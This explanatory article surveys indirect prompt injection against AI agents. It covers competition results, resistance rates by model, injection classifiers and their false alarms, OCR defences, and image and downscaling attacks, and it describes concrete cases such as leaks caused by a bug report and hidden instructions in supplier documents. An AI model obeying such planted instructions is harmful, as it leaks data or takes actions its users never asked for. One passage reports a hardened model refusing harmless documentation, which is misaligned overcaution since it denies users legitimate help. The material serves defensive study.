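A visible instruction can go unnoticed, even though anyone could read it, because people give documents to an agent so that they don't have to read them. Nobody needed to open the EchoLeak email, and the bracket buyer may see only the agent's comparison of the three offers.

The agent's answer may give no sign of an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in 34 of the 41 scenarios, keep any trace of it out of the final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it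 out of the summary.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. They could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Most agent software logs each step, but the researchers consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

Reading the original document may not help much either. Chang and colleagues examined six published attacks on real products, and five used visible text. In one, an attacker posted what looked like an ordinary bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent asked to deal with the report copied information from private projects into a public one. In another, the visible text was in code, so a person couldn't understand it. Chang and colleagues chose the six attacks for variety, so five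 out of six is not an estimate of how common visible attacks are.

Judge Spader found the white text in Elliott's court filing because it left gaps on the page, which a visible request doesn't do. Someone reading the bracket quotation on Monday would see a supplier asking for a form back, which suppliers often do. That person would be more likely to object if the agent asked, "Shall I send our current prices to this address?", but they would then be checking the agent's action rather than the document.

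### Do newer models resist?

Newer models resist injections much better than older ones. Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which all 13 models were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

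Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes newer results from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a test of indirect injection:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
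| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published these figures for its own models and its rivals', but an outside company, Gray Swan, built the test.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would work is

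1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan had earlier measured a 4.7% success rate for single attacks on Opus 4.5. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the rate would reach 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so repetition helped the attacker a great deal but less than predicted, probably because some of the test's targets were much harder to break than others.

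Results also vary with the agent's job. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Opus 5 did far better in a web browser, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the true share of vulnerable tasks could still be as high as 2.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

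OpenAI's tests suggest that outside content remains harder to handle than a hostile user. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, failed against slightly fewer of the indirect attacks, at 2.94%, but Sol was the most robust version in Anthropic's results, so a model's ranking evidently depends on the test.

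The resistance of better models is consistent with the argument from missing context, because a model can use the user's request to judge a document and a scanner at the gateway cannot. But a company benefits only if it uses a resistant model, and Liu and colleagues expect cost to lead many companies to choose models that are still vulnerable.

Standard tests may also contain too few attacks that look like part of the user's task. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, and none of the attacks worked. They then had a model rewrite the attacks so that each concerned the same subject as the user's task and took effect only under a stated condition. The new attacks kept the agent's planned steps and changed only their content, such as a recipient or an amount. Seven of the 40 succeeded.

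This was a small test of one model, Luna, which the researchers picked partly for its perfect score on the original cases, so its results could only get worse. But a dishonest supplier would want attacks like the rewritten ones, because an agent already preparing an order for brackets could send it to the wrong address without taking any unusual step.

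## Can a better text classifier close the gap?

Ravia partly blamed EchoLeak on a shortage of realistic examples for training classifiers. Classifiers trained on better examples catch nearly every attack in some tests, but they do much worse on unfamiliar text. Training also cannot give a classifier information that is missing from the file.

### How a classifier learns

An injection classifier learns from texts labelled as harmless or injected. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with about 19,000 passages from SQuAD, a public collection of reading-comprehension texts, and another 19,000 from TriviaQA, a similar collection. They left 40% of the passages clean and inserted an instruction into the rest, at the beginning (15% of all passages), middle (30%) or end (15%). Models trained on only one position were much worse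 at finding instructions in other positions.

The model reads a passage and produces two numbers, *z*₀ for harmless and *z*₁ for injected. These give a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₀) + exp(*z*₁))

Training adjusts the model so that injected passages score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The trained classifier flags any text that scores above a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose whichever label, injected or harmless, scored higher, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

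Because a lower threshold trades more false alarms for fewer missed attacks, the best one depends on what each mistake costs. If the score were a reliable probability, a company could calculate it. Let *M* be the cost of a missed attack and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Passing a text has an expected cost of *sM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *s*)*F*, so flagging is cheaper when

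*s* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A company that considers a missed attack 99 times as costly as a false alarm should therefore flag anything that scores above 0.01.

Real scores are not reliable enough for this. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, as a classifier five times, changing only the random seed. The five versions performed about equally well, but their best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

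Accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, can also be misleading. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant. In the first phase, 0.814% of submissions fully succeeded. A program that always predicted failure would be about 99.2% accurate but would identify none of the successful attacks.

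### Small classifiers and large judges

A developer can prompt a general-purpose model to classify each passage instead of training a small classifier. This requires no training examples, but a large model costs more to run.

Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on passages with inserted instructions to advertise a product, spread propaganda or send readers to a phishing site. Two fairly small general-purpose models did poorly as judges. On the SQuAD passages, Llama 3 8B averaged 78.74% accuracy and Qwen2 7B averaged 42.54%.

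Existing classifiers were unreliable too. One from the security company Protect AI worked only on attacks that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard, which missed most of the injected PDFs in *CrackedPDFs*, caught 39.55% of one type of attack when it came at the beginning of a passage and 86% when it came in the middle.

Chen and colleagues also trained their own classifiers, which did far better. The DeBERTa-based one detected 99.12% of the injected TriviaQA passages on average, although the training data contained only the simplest type of attack. The false positive rate was at most 0.22% on clean passages from the collection used in training, but ranged from 0.44% to 27.33% on those from the other collection, depending on the model and the collection. Training with fewer injected examples reduced false positives but reduced detection by more.

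These passages are mostly factual prose, in which almost any instruction looks out of place. A classifier trained on such prose may have learned to detect instructions in general rather than malicious ones. It would then be little help in a purchasing department, because suppliers' quotations are full of legitimate instructions about how to order, pay and return goods.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, designed a test in which harmless and malicious prompts look more alike. It covers six kinds of assistant, including ones for shopping, travel and Python programming. Each attack starts with a normal question for that assistant and then moves on to a malicious request. The harmless prompts have the same structure and contain words common in attacks, but they end with a legitimate request. Kholkar and Ahuja tested five small classifiers and two general-purpose models, and the ranges below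 cover all six assistants:

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 24–100% |
| Deepset | 0–1% | 17–100% |
| Protect AI | 15–31% | 27–82% |
| InjecGuard | 36–100% | 1–100% |
| Fmops | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (judge) | 58–76% | 20–63% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 7–16% | 3–13% |

GPT-4o had the best balance between catching attacks and letting harmless prompts through, while the much smaller Llama model did poorly. But GPT-4o had also helped write the test prompts, which may have made them easier for it to classify. For five of the six assistants, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts. Random guessing would have done better, so someone may have mixed up the labels.

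Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own classifiers on similar prompts, one for each of three assistants. These missed at most 0.15% of the attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of the harmless prompts. The method did much worse on other researchers' tests. Its accuracy was 54.77% on a set of indirect injections, and it flagged about 21% of the prompts in NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks.

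### Harmless text that looks like an attack

*InjecGuard* (2024), which introduced NotInject and the InjecGuard classifier, attributes many false alarms to a shortcut that classifiers learn. Words such as "ignore" are so common in attacks that a classifier treats the words themselves as evidence of an attack. Models trained to resist injections can learn the same shortcut. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that one such model refused harmless documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing file versions.

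Shire and Kim measured the problem with 872 harmless prompts from public collections, all touching on subjects such as security, system prompts or instructions. The DeBERTa classifier had an F1 of 0.988 on the standard test and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts there, but it flagged 31.4% of the 872. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks.

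Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, because many harmless prompts scored above 0.9, as high as real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher. With the best threshold for each version of the DeBERTa classifier, the false positive rate still averaged 22.6%.

Shire and Kim also added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. On 600 test prompts they had written in a similar style, the false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the 872 public prompts, it barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. The classifier had learned to recognise one style of harmless prompt without getting better at the others. They did not test whether training examples closer to the public prompts would help.

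Few suppliers write about system prompts, so a purchasing department should not expect a third of its mail to be flagged. But ordinary professional language can also cause false alarms. The word-frequency classifier flagged 25.2% of 250 harmless legal texts and none of 250 medical ones. That is worrying for a company that scans contracts, although this was the simplest of the trained classifiers.

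Some newer models cause fewer false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several safety models on NotInject and found false positive rates from zero to 10.62%. But these models screen for harmful content in general, and a low false positive rate does not show that they catch injections. Shire and Kim tested two general safety models, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3, which raised fewer false alarms than the DeBERTa classifier but caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks.

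A false alarm does less damage if the software deletes a suspicious sentence instead of blocking the whole file. Chen and colleagues split documents into sentences, classified each one and removed those that looked like injections. This removed 80% to 100% of the inserted instructions, depending on the attack and its position, and rarely deleted anything a model needed to answer questions about a clean document. In the bracket supplier's form, though, the sentence most likely to be deleted is the request to return the form, and the buyer needs that request on Thursday.

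### Adding the user's request

A developer can supply some of the missing context by giving the classifier the user's request along with the file. Chang and colleagues define the input they classify as the injected instruction together with the user's authorised task and the system's context. A classifier with this information could flag the supplier's request on Monday, when the buyer wants only a comparison, and pass it on Thursday, when the buyer wants the form returned.

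Giving the classifier the user's request as well as the file could prevent many errors. Suppose employees use the quotation 100 times. In 60 cases they want a comparison, so returning the form would be harmful. In 30 they want the form returned. In the other ten they say only "deal with this quotation", and returning the form would be harmful in four. A scanner that has only the file does best by always blocking the quotation, which is wrong in the 36 cases where returning the form is harmless. A classifier that also has the request can block the 60 comparisons and pass the rest, so it is wrong only in the four harmful cases among the unclear requests.

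*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector called MELON that uses the request differently. MELON records the agent's actions as it works on the user's task, then runs the agent again on the same material with the request replaced by a harmless one for a summary. If the agent repeats any of its earlier actions, MELON raises an alarm, on the assumption that the material prompted them.

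If an agent emails the form in both runs on Monday, it is evidently acting on the quotation. On Thursday, a well-behaved agent sends the form only in the run with the buyer's real request, so MELON does not intervene. But an agent that follows instructions too readily might send the form in both runs on Thursday too, and MELON would then block an email the buyer had asked for.

Both methods have to wait until someone makes a request, and the verdict applies only to that request, so neither is file scanning. If the agent retrieves the quotation for 200 different requests, the system has to make 200 checks, whereas a scanner at the mail gateway makes one. MELON also has to run the agent twice for each check.

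Requests such as "deal with this quotation" remain ambiguous. An attack can also fit the request, as when the buyer asks the agent to pay an invoice on which a fraudster has changed the account number. The request and the invoice both call for a payment, and neither contains the supplier's real account number. To spot the fraud, the classifier would need the company's supplier records.

Even when the user's request is enough to show whether a piece of text is an injection, an attacker may be able to mislead the model that reads the request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian attacked an email assistant that had its user's instructions, and revised emails still misled it almost every time.

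### Why test scores overstate protection

Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences, including MELON and several classifiers, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of those defences had attack success rates close to zero in their original papers.

The original tests mostly used fixed collections of known attacks. Developers often train a classifier on similar examples, so a high score may show only that it recognises familiar kinds of attack. A real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. Chen and colleagues, Kholkar and Ahuja, and Shire and Kim all used attacks that did not adapt to the classifier, so their detection rates probably overstate how often it would catch a determined attacker.

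Nasr and colleagues also found that many of the successful attacks were not obviously malicious. A classifier could not have flagged them out of context without raising many more false alarms.

Published scores are also hard to compare. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Barcha Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the results of 88 studies, along with the models and attacks behind each result. Nasr and colleagues found no common test procedure even among the 12 defences they examined. A company choosing between two products therefore cannot assume that the one with the higher advertised score is better.

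### The comparison with SQL injection

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection gives people false hope. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare because a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults. Language models do not themselves distinguish commands from data, and classifiers, extra training and labels around outside text are all attempts to add that distinction.

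He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises companies to limit the damage an attack can do, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

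He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack. This objection applies less to a trained classifier, which can recognise some rewordings. But he also warns customers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The case for imperfect filters is that they make attacks more expensive. If a classifier catches a share *r* of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught, an attacker needs an average of

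1 / (1 − *r*)

attempts to get one past it. That is ten attempts for a classifier that catches 90% and 100 for one that catches 99%. Failed attempts also give the company a chance to notice. David C himself recommends looking for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

The LLMail-Inject results lend this some support. About one submission in 123 fully succeeded in the first phase and one in 297 in the second. But the filters explain only part of these low rates, because the assistant also had to retrieve the email and send the right content to the right address. Nasr and colleagues likewise accept that classifiers are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

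How much extra effort the attacker needs depends on whether they can test their wording in private. Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier are both open source, so an attacker can download a copy and try different wordings on it. The company then sees only the finished email, and the same wording will get past every other customer with the same classifier and threshold. If the classifier is private, the bracket supplier has to test wordings on the company, and each blocked quotation could draw attention to the supplier.

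## Does reading the text in images with OCR solve the problem?

OCR solves part of the problem. It recovers clear lettering well, so a scanner can check the words in an image like any other text. But a vision-language model can sometimes read lettering that OCR misses, and the scanner still has to classify the recovered text by its meaning.

### Words without a text layer

A scan or photograph of a letter is a grid of coloured dots, which a PDF can store as a picture of the page without containing any text characters. The same is true of a screenshot or a chart pasted into a report as an image. Software that extracts only the text layer would therefore miss a request in the bracket supplier's stamp.

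A vision-language model doesn't need a separate OCR step to read text in an image. It divides the image into small patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists together with the tokens of the system prompt and the user's request. It has learned in training which visual patterns go with which words, so it can read the text without first producing a transcript that a text filter could inspect.

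Most of these models read text in images well. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test in which researchers laid instructions over images and asked models to return the text. Most models found the instructions more than 80% of the time, and their transcripts scored about 0.85 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match.

### A comparison that works in one direction

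PhantomLint catches white text by comparing the stored text with the picture of the page, but it looks for only one kind of difference. Let *T* be the words in the text layer and *O* the words that OCR reads from the page. Murray's tool looks for suspicious words in

*T* \ *O*,

which means the words that are in *T* but not in *O*. The words in the supplier's stamp are in *O* but not in *T*. PhantomLint would not even run OCR on the stamp, because it starts from blocks of stored text and the stamp has none.

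Reversing the comparison to look for words in *O* \ *T* would flag ordinary scans, which have no text layer. *T* is then empty, so the difference contains every word on the page. The company would get an alarm for every scanned invoice and signed delivery note, and more for logos and charts. If someone has run OCR on a scan to make it searchable, *T* and *O* are almost identical. The supplier's request is then in both, so neither comparison finds it.

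### OCR followed by a classifier

The obvious repair is to run OCR on every picture and give the recovered words to an injection classifier. If OCR recovers a share *c* of the instructions in pictures, and the classifier recognises a share *r* of those, the scanner catches

*c* × *r*

of them. With 95% for OCR and 90% for the classifier, that is 85.5%.

OCR can recover nearly all the text in an image when the lettering is clear. *DIVA* (2026) studies jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules. The researchers laid harmful keywords over images, and the OCR program EasyOCR found the keyword every time. They still did not consider OCR with a keyword filter a practical defence. They thought a useful check would have to consider the extracted text together with the picture and the user's prompt.

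In *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), OCR extracted the words from the attack images, but a classifier based on Llama 2 judged them harmless because the words alone did not reveal what the attacker wanted.

The bracket supplier doesn't need such a sophisticated method. Suppose the stamp contains an instruction to fill in the form and return it. OCR extracts the sentence perfectly, but the scanner still can't determine whether the buyer will want the form returned, just as it couldn't if the sentence were in ordinary type.

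Deleting every instruction found in a picture would also remove useful ones. The test images in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* include both helpful and misleading instructions, since an agent sometimes needs to act on a sign. A purchasing agent may likewise need the handling instructions on a photographed label.

### What OCR and models can make out

A scanner that protects a model should be able to read everything the model can read. PhantomLint blurs faint text, which would be wrong for this job because a model may read text that no person notices.

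OCR can also fail on clearly visible text. *TYPO* (2026) tested EasyOCR followed by Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on pictures from image generators, and simple changes to the layout of the words disrupted the OCR. This is evidence only about the weakness of OCR, because the study did not test whether an assistant would read and follow such words in a document.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, measured how type size affects models. They gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, first as text and then as black type on white images 1,024 pixels wide, in twelve sizes. The table shows how often a model gave an answer that could help with the request:

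| Model | As text | As an image, best size | As an image, 6-pixel type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

With 6-pixel type, the attack almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude, but it worked on Qwen about a quarter of the time. At 8 pixels, it worked on Mistral 67.9% of the time. A scanner whose OCR fails on 8-pixel type will miss instructions that Mistral can read.

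Increasing the type size beyond 10 to 12 pixels made little difference, so poor legibility cannot explain why GPT-4o answered 36% of the requests as text but at most 8% as images. The model could evidently read the larger type but was less likely to comply with requests in images.

Balakrishnan and colleagues' results mainly show how well a model's safety training carries over from text to pictures. They do not show how often a third party could hijack an agent, because the requests were harmful in themselves and the user's message told the model to follow the instructions in the image. The researchers also switched off the providers' filters for the three commercial models.

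Tiny or blurred type does not reliably protect a model from instructions in an image. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) adjusted the pixels of degraded images to bring other models' embeddings of them closer to those of the original text. The aim was to make the text readable to the model without making it legible to people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of 50 heavily blurred requests before the adjustment and 28% afterwards. The 50 requests were ones that suited the method, each image took about two and a half hours, and nobody tested whether OCR could read the results.

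A company could scan documents with a vision-language model instead of OCR, but these models also miss some text. *Making MLLMs Blind* (2026) reports that tiny, partly covered, handwritten and decorative lettering caused problems across 28 models, and that even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 struggled with tiny text. The paper studies content moderation, where an attacker wants the model to miss words that people can read. In document scanning, the risk is that the scanner's model misses words that the agent's model can read. Using the same model for both would reduce this risk, although the two systems might still resize the image differently.

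### Writing hidden in a photograph

The supplier can write the request in plain letters if the scanner ignores pictures, but has a reason to make the letters faint if the scanner uses OCR or a person is likely to look.

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, studied how faint the letters can be. They put instructions into ordinary photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023. An attack succeeded if the model returned a phrase the attacker chose instead of describing the photograph. With bright purple letters, success rates ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the wording.

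The researchers then coloured the letters to match the average colour of the area behind them, and the attack worked 18% of the time. Making the letters lighter than the background by 15 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 raised the success rate to 52%, and 20 steps raised it to 64%. Blending each pixel of the letters into the photograph hid them better, but the success rate never exceeded 10%. Attacks with small letters also failed more often.

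An attacker who hides writing from people must therefore accept that the model will miss it more often. This trade-off helps defenders, since letters clear enough for a model to read reliably are often clear enough for OCR. But the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and it received the photograph without a user request, so it had no other instruction to follow.

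### Are pictures a weaker channel than text?

For most models, an instruction in a picture is less effective than the same instruction in text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, compared the two directly. They took 191 documents with a question about each, inserted an instruction, and gave each document to six models as text and as page images. The system prompt told the models not to trust the document. One kind of instruction asked the model to add a line after its answer, and another asked it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase:

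| Model | Added line, text | Added line, image | Replaced answer, text | Replaced answer, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 73.8% | 5.0% | 98.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% | 0% | 29.5% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 47.3% | 30.6% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% | 0.6% | 3.6% | 0% |

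Image attacks were weaker than text attacks in every case where the text attack worked at all, but the size of the difference varied widely. Qwen rarely followed instructions in an image to add a line, but it followed instructions to replace its answer 78% of the time. Testing only instructions to add a line would have made Qwen look safe.

The protection also depended on how the attacker presented the instruction. When the instruction was on its own page and referred to the user's question, Qwen added the requested text in more than half of the image trials. Larger type and sharper images also made attacks more effective. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker try eight wordings, the gap between text and images largely closed for Qwen and Gemini in two of the three kinds of attack, but not for GPT-5-nano.

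The models had often read the instructions they didn't follow. They could transcribe an instruction and identify it as one, and they followed it more often when the user authorised them to, even though the page was the same. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Repeat-After-Me* that models may get less training in following instructions from images, and so treat words in a picture as data.

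Some researchers have tried to defend against prompt injection by converting untrusted text into images before the model reads it, but this can make the model less useful. On questions that required two separate passages, Qwen's score with page images was 62% of its score with text, though most of the other models lost little or nothing.

A weaker channel can still be the better choice for an attacker if nobody scans it. Averaged over the six models, the instruction to add a line worked 63.0% of the time in text and 9.6% of the time in images. If a scanner catches a share *r* of text instructions, the success rate for text falls to

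63.0% × (1 − *r*).

This is below 9.6% once *r* exceeds about 85%. If a company has a text scanner better than that but doesn't check pictures, the supplier would do better to use the stamp, even though the agent's model usually ignores it.

### A stronger attack, and three OCR defences

Those tests mostly used small, cheap models and fixed instructions. Chen and colleagues attacked larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept revising their instructions. Each model had to answer a question about an image of a document. In one scenario, the system prompt contained private details about an invented person, and the attacker tried to extract one of those details. In the other, the attacker tried to make the model use a tool, such as one for paying a bill, with the exact inputs the attacker had chosen.

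Four other image attacks succeeded at most 18% of the time on the three commercial models in these scenarios. Three of them adjusted the image's pixels, using other models as a guide. The fourth, which reached the 18%, wrote a description of the attacker's task into the image. Chen and colleagues instead added one line at the top of the image with the opening words of the reply the attacker wanted. The model can begin with those words and still answer the user's question.

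Another model then rewrote the line up to 1,600 times per document in response to the results. The attack extracted private details from Claude Opus 4.7 in 90% of cases and from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 99%. It triggered the chosen tool in 47% of cases for Claude and GPT-5.5, and 85% for Gemini. Without rewriting, a line based on earlier successes triggered the tool in 6% of cases for Claude and GPT-5.5, and 75% for Gemini.

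These models are no longer their developers' newest, and a real attacker might not get 1,600 attempts against a particular company. But an attacker can practise privately on the same commercial models. Of the images that triggered a tool on Claude, 43% also worked on GPT-5.5 without changes. Chen and colleagues placed the image in the user's message, and they expect the attack to be less effective when the image comes from a tool, as it does when an agent fetches the file itself.

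The added line was clear enough for OCR to read, which makes this a useful test of OCR as a defence. In each of the three OCR defences, GPT-5-mini transcribed the image, and the main model received both the transcript and the original image. The table shows how often the tool attack still worked, with a plain written warning for comparison:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
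|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data, no OCR | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| OCR transcript with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same transcript, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR transcript, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Removing injections from the transcript helped least, probably because the instruction was still in the image. The warnings seem to account for much of the improvement for Claude and Gemini. No defence brought the attack success rate close to zero for all three models, and the attacker had not adapted to any of the defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

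A company can close this gap by giving the model only the transcript, as Thomson Reuters does with CoCounsel. The model then receives the same words the scanner checked, and any text OCR misses cannot reach it. But the model loses the shape of a chart, the layout of a drawing and anything else OCR does not record.

OCR also turns an instruction in an image into ordinary text, which models are more likely to follow. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen followed instructions in OCR transcripts far more often than the same instructions in page images. A company that uses OCR this way without a good classifier could therefore make some attacks more effective.

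Attacks that combine text with an image can also succeed more often than text alone. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a chat channel, with prompts that warned it against injections. An outsider tried to make it overwrite one of its own configuration files. With text alone, the attack never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked on Gemini 32% of the time. With a text message and an image, it worked 90% of the time on GPT-5.5 and every time on Gemini. A scanner that checks the message and the image separately might miss an attack that depends on both.

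### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes a web agent of this kind. At each step, the agent receives the user's request, a record of its earlier screenshots and actions, and a screenshot of the current page, then chooses its next action. It never receives the page's code, so every word on the page reaches it as pixels. There is also no file to scan in advance, because each click can bring up a new page.

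Developers publish results for agents of this kind, but the headline figures do not separate instructions in text from instructions in pictures. Anthropic tested browser agents against an attacker with 100 attempts in each situation. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. VentureBeat reported much worse figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent with a graphical interface than in one that wrote code. But the two agents had different jobs as well as different inputs, so the comparison does not show that pictures caused the difference. The Decoder reported a perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in the browser, but that does not show whether pictures make a difference either.

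An attack on a screenshot need not contain any text for OCR to find. An attacker can instead optimise a small area of the image, called a patch, to steer the model. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on open-source agents. By the paper's measure of targeted attacks, the patches succeeded in 84.5% of 600 cases, but they produced the intended effect on the computer in only 20.3%. An attack that influences a model's output can still fail when the software turns that output into a click.

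Words that are harmless in themselves can also lead an agent into a trap. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built web pages with pop-ups that looked like everyday notices, such as a security check or an expired session. The pop-ups' buttons led to malicious downloads, fake sign-in pages or requests for permissions. The destinations were in the page's code and did not appear in the screenshot.

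Malicious pop-ups led a screenshot-only agent, built on the small model Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete the attacker's goal in 92.0% of runs. OCR could read every word of these pop-ups, but a legitimate website might use the same words. Several defences had reduced the attack success rate to almost zero on older test pages, where the pop-up openly stated the malicious task.

The SnapGuard detector did best against the new pages, cutting the attack success rate to 24.3%. It combines a check of the screenshot's visual complexity with a search for action phrases in the text that OCR extracts. Nearly all its alarms came from the complexity check, so OCR contributed very little. When the attacker could revise the pop-up up to ten times, using SnapGuard's reports as feedback, the success rate rose to 78.3%.

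Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages, and it then stopped all the original attacks. But when they replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the retrained detector flagged 38.9% of them for the screenshot agent, compared with 1.1% before retraining. For an agent that also received a list of the page's buttons and links, it flagged 76.7%.

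## Can the model see a different image from the one scanned?

It can, because many AI systems shrink large images before the model receives them. A scanner that runs OCR on the original file may check an image that the model never receives. PDFs can cause a similar mismatch when two programs extract different text from the same file, but with images an attacker can calculate in advance what the model will receive.

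### One pixel in sixteen

Suppose the bracket supplier's quotation includes a product photograph measuring 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and the agent's software shrinks it to 512 by 512. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, keeps one pixel from each four-by-four block and discards the other 15, so the model sees only 6.25% of the original pixels.

An attacker who knows which pixels will survive shrinking needs to change only those. For example, all 16 pixels in a pale grey block might have a brightness of 200, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the attacker sets the surviving pixel to 10, shrinking turns the whole block into a single, almost black pixel. If the attacker does this in every block along the strokes of a letter, the model receives a dark letter on a pale background.

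In the original, the change is much harder to see. The block's average brightness falls from 200 to

(15 × 200 + 10) / 16 ≈ 188,

so the letter is a faint speckle that a busy background could hide. OCR on the original may find no words at all. A larger photograph hides them even better. If the software shrinks the image by eight in each direction, it keeps one pixel in 64, and the average falls only to about 197.

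### Methods that blend pixels

Other methods calculate each new pixel from several old ones. Bilinear scaling averages the closest 2×2 block of pixels, giving nearer pixels more weight. Bicubic scaling uses a 4×4 block and sets the weights with a smooth curve.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much control these methods give an attacker. Xiao and colleagues had already shown that images could change their appearance when software shrank them, but nobody had explained why so many methods were vulnerable. For a square image, let *β* be the factor by which the software shrinks each side, and *σ* the width in pixels of the window it uses for each new pixel. The share of the original that can affect the result is at most

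*σ*² / *β*².

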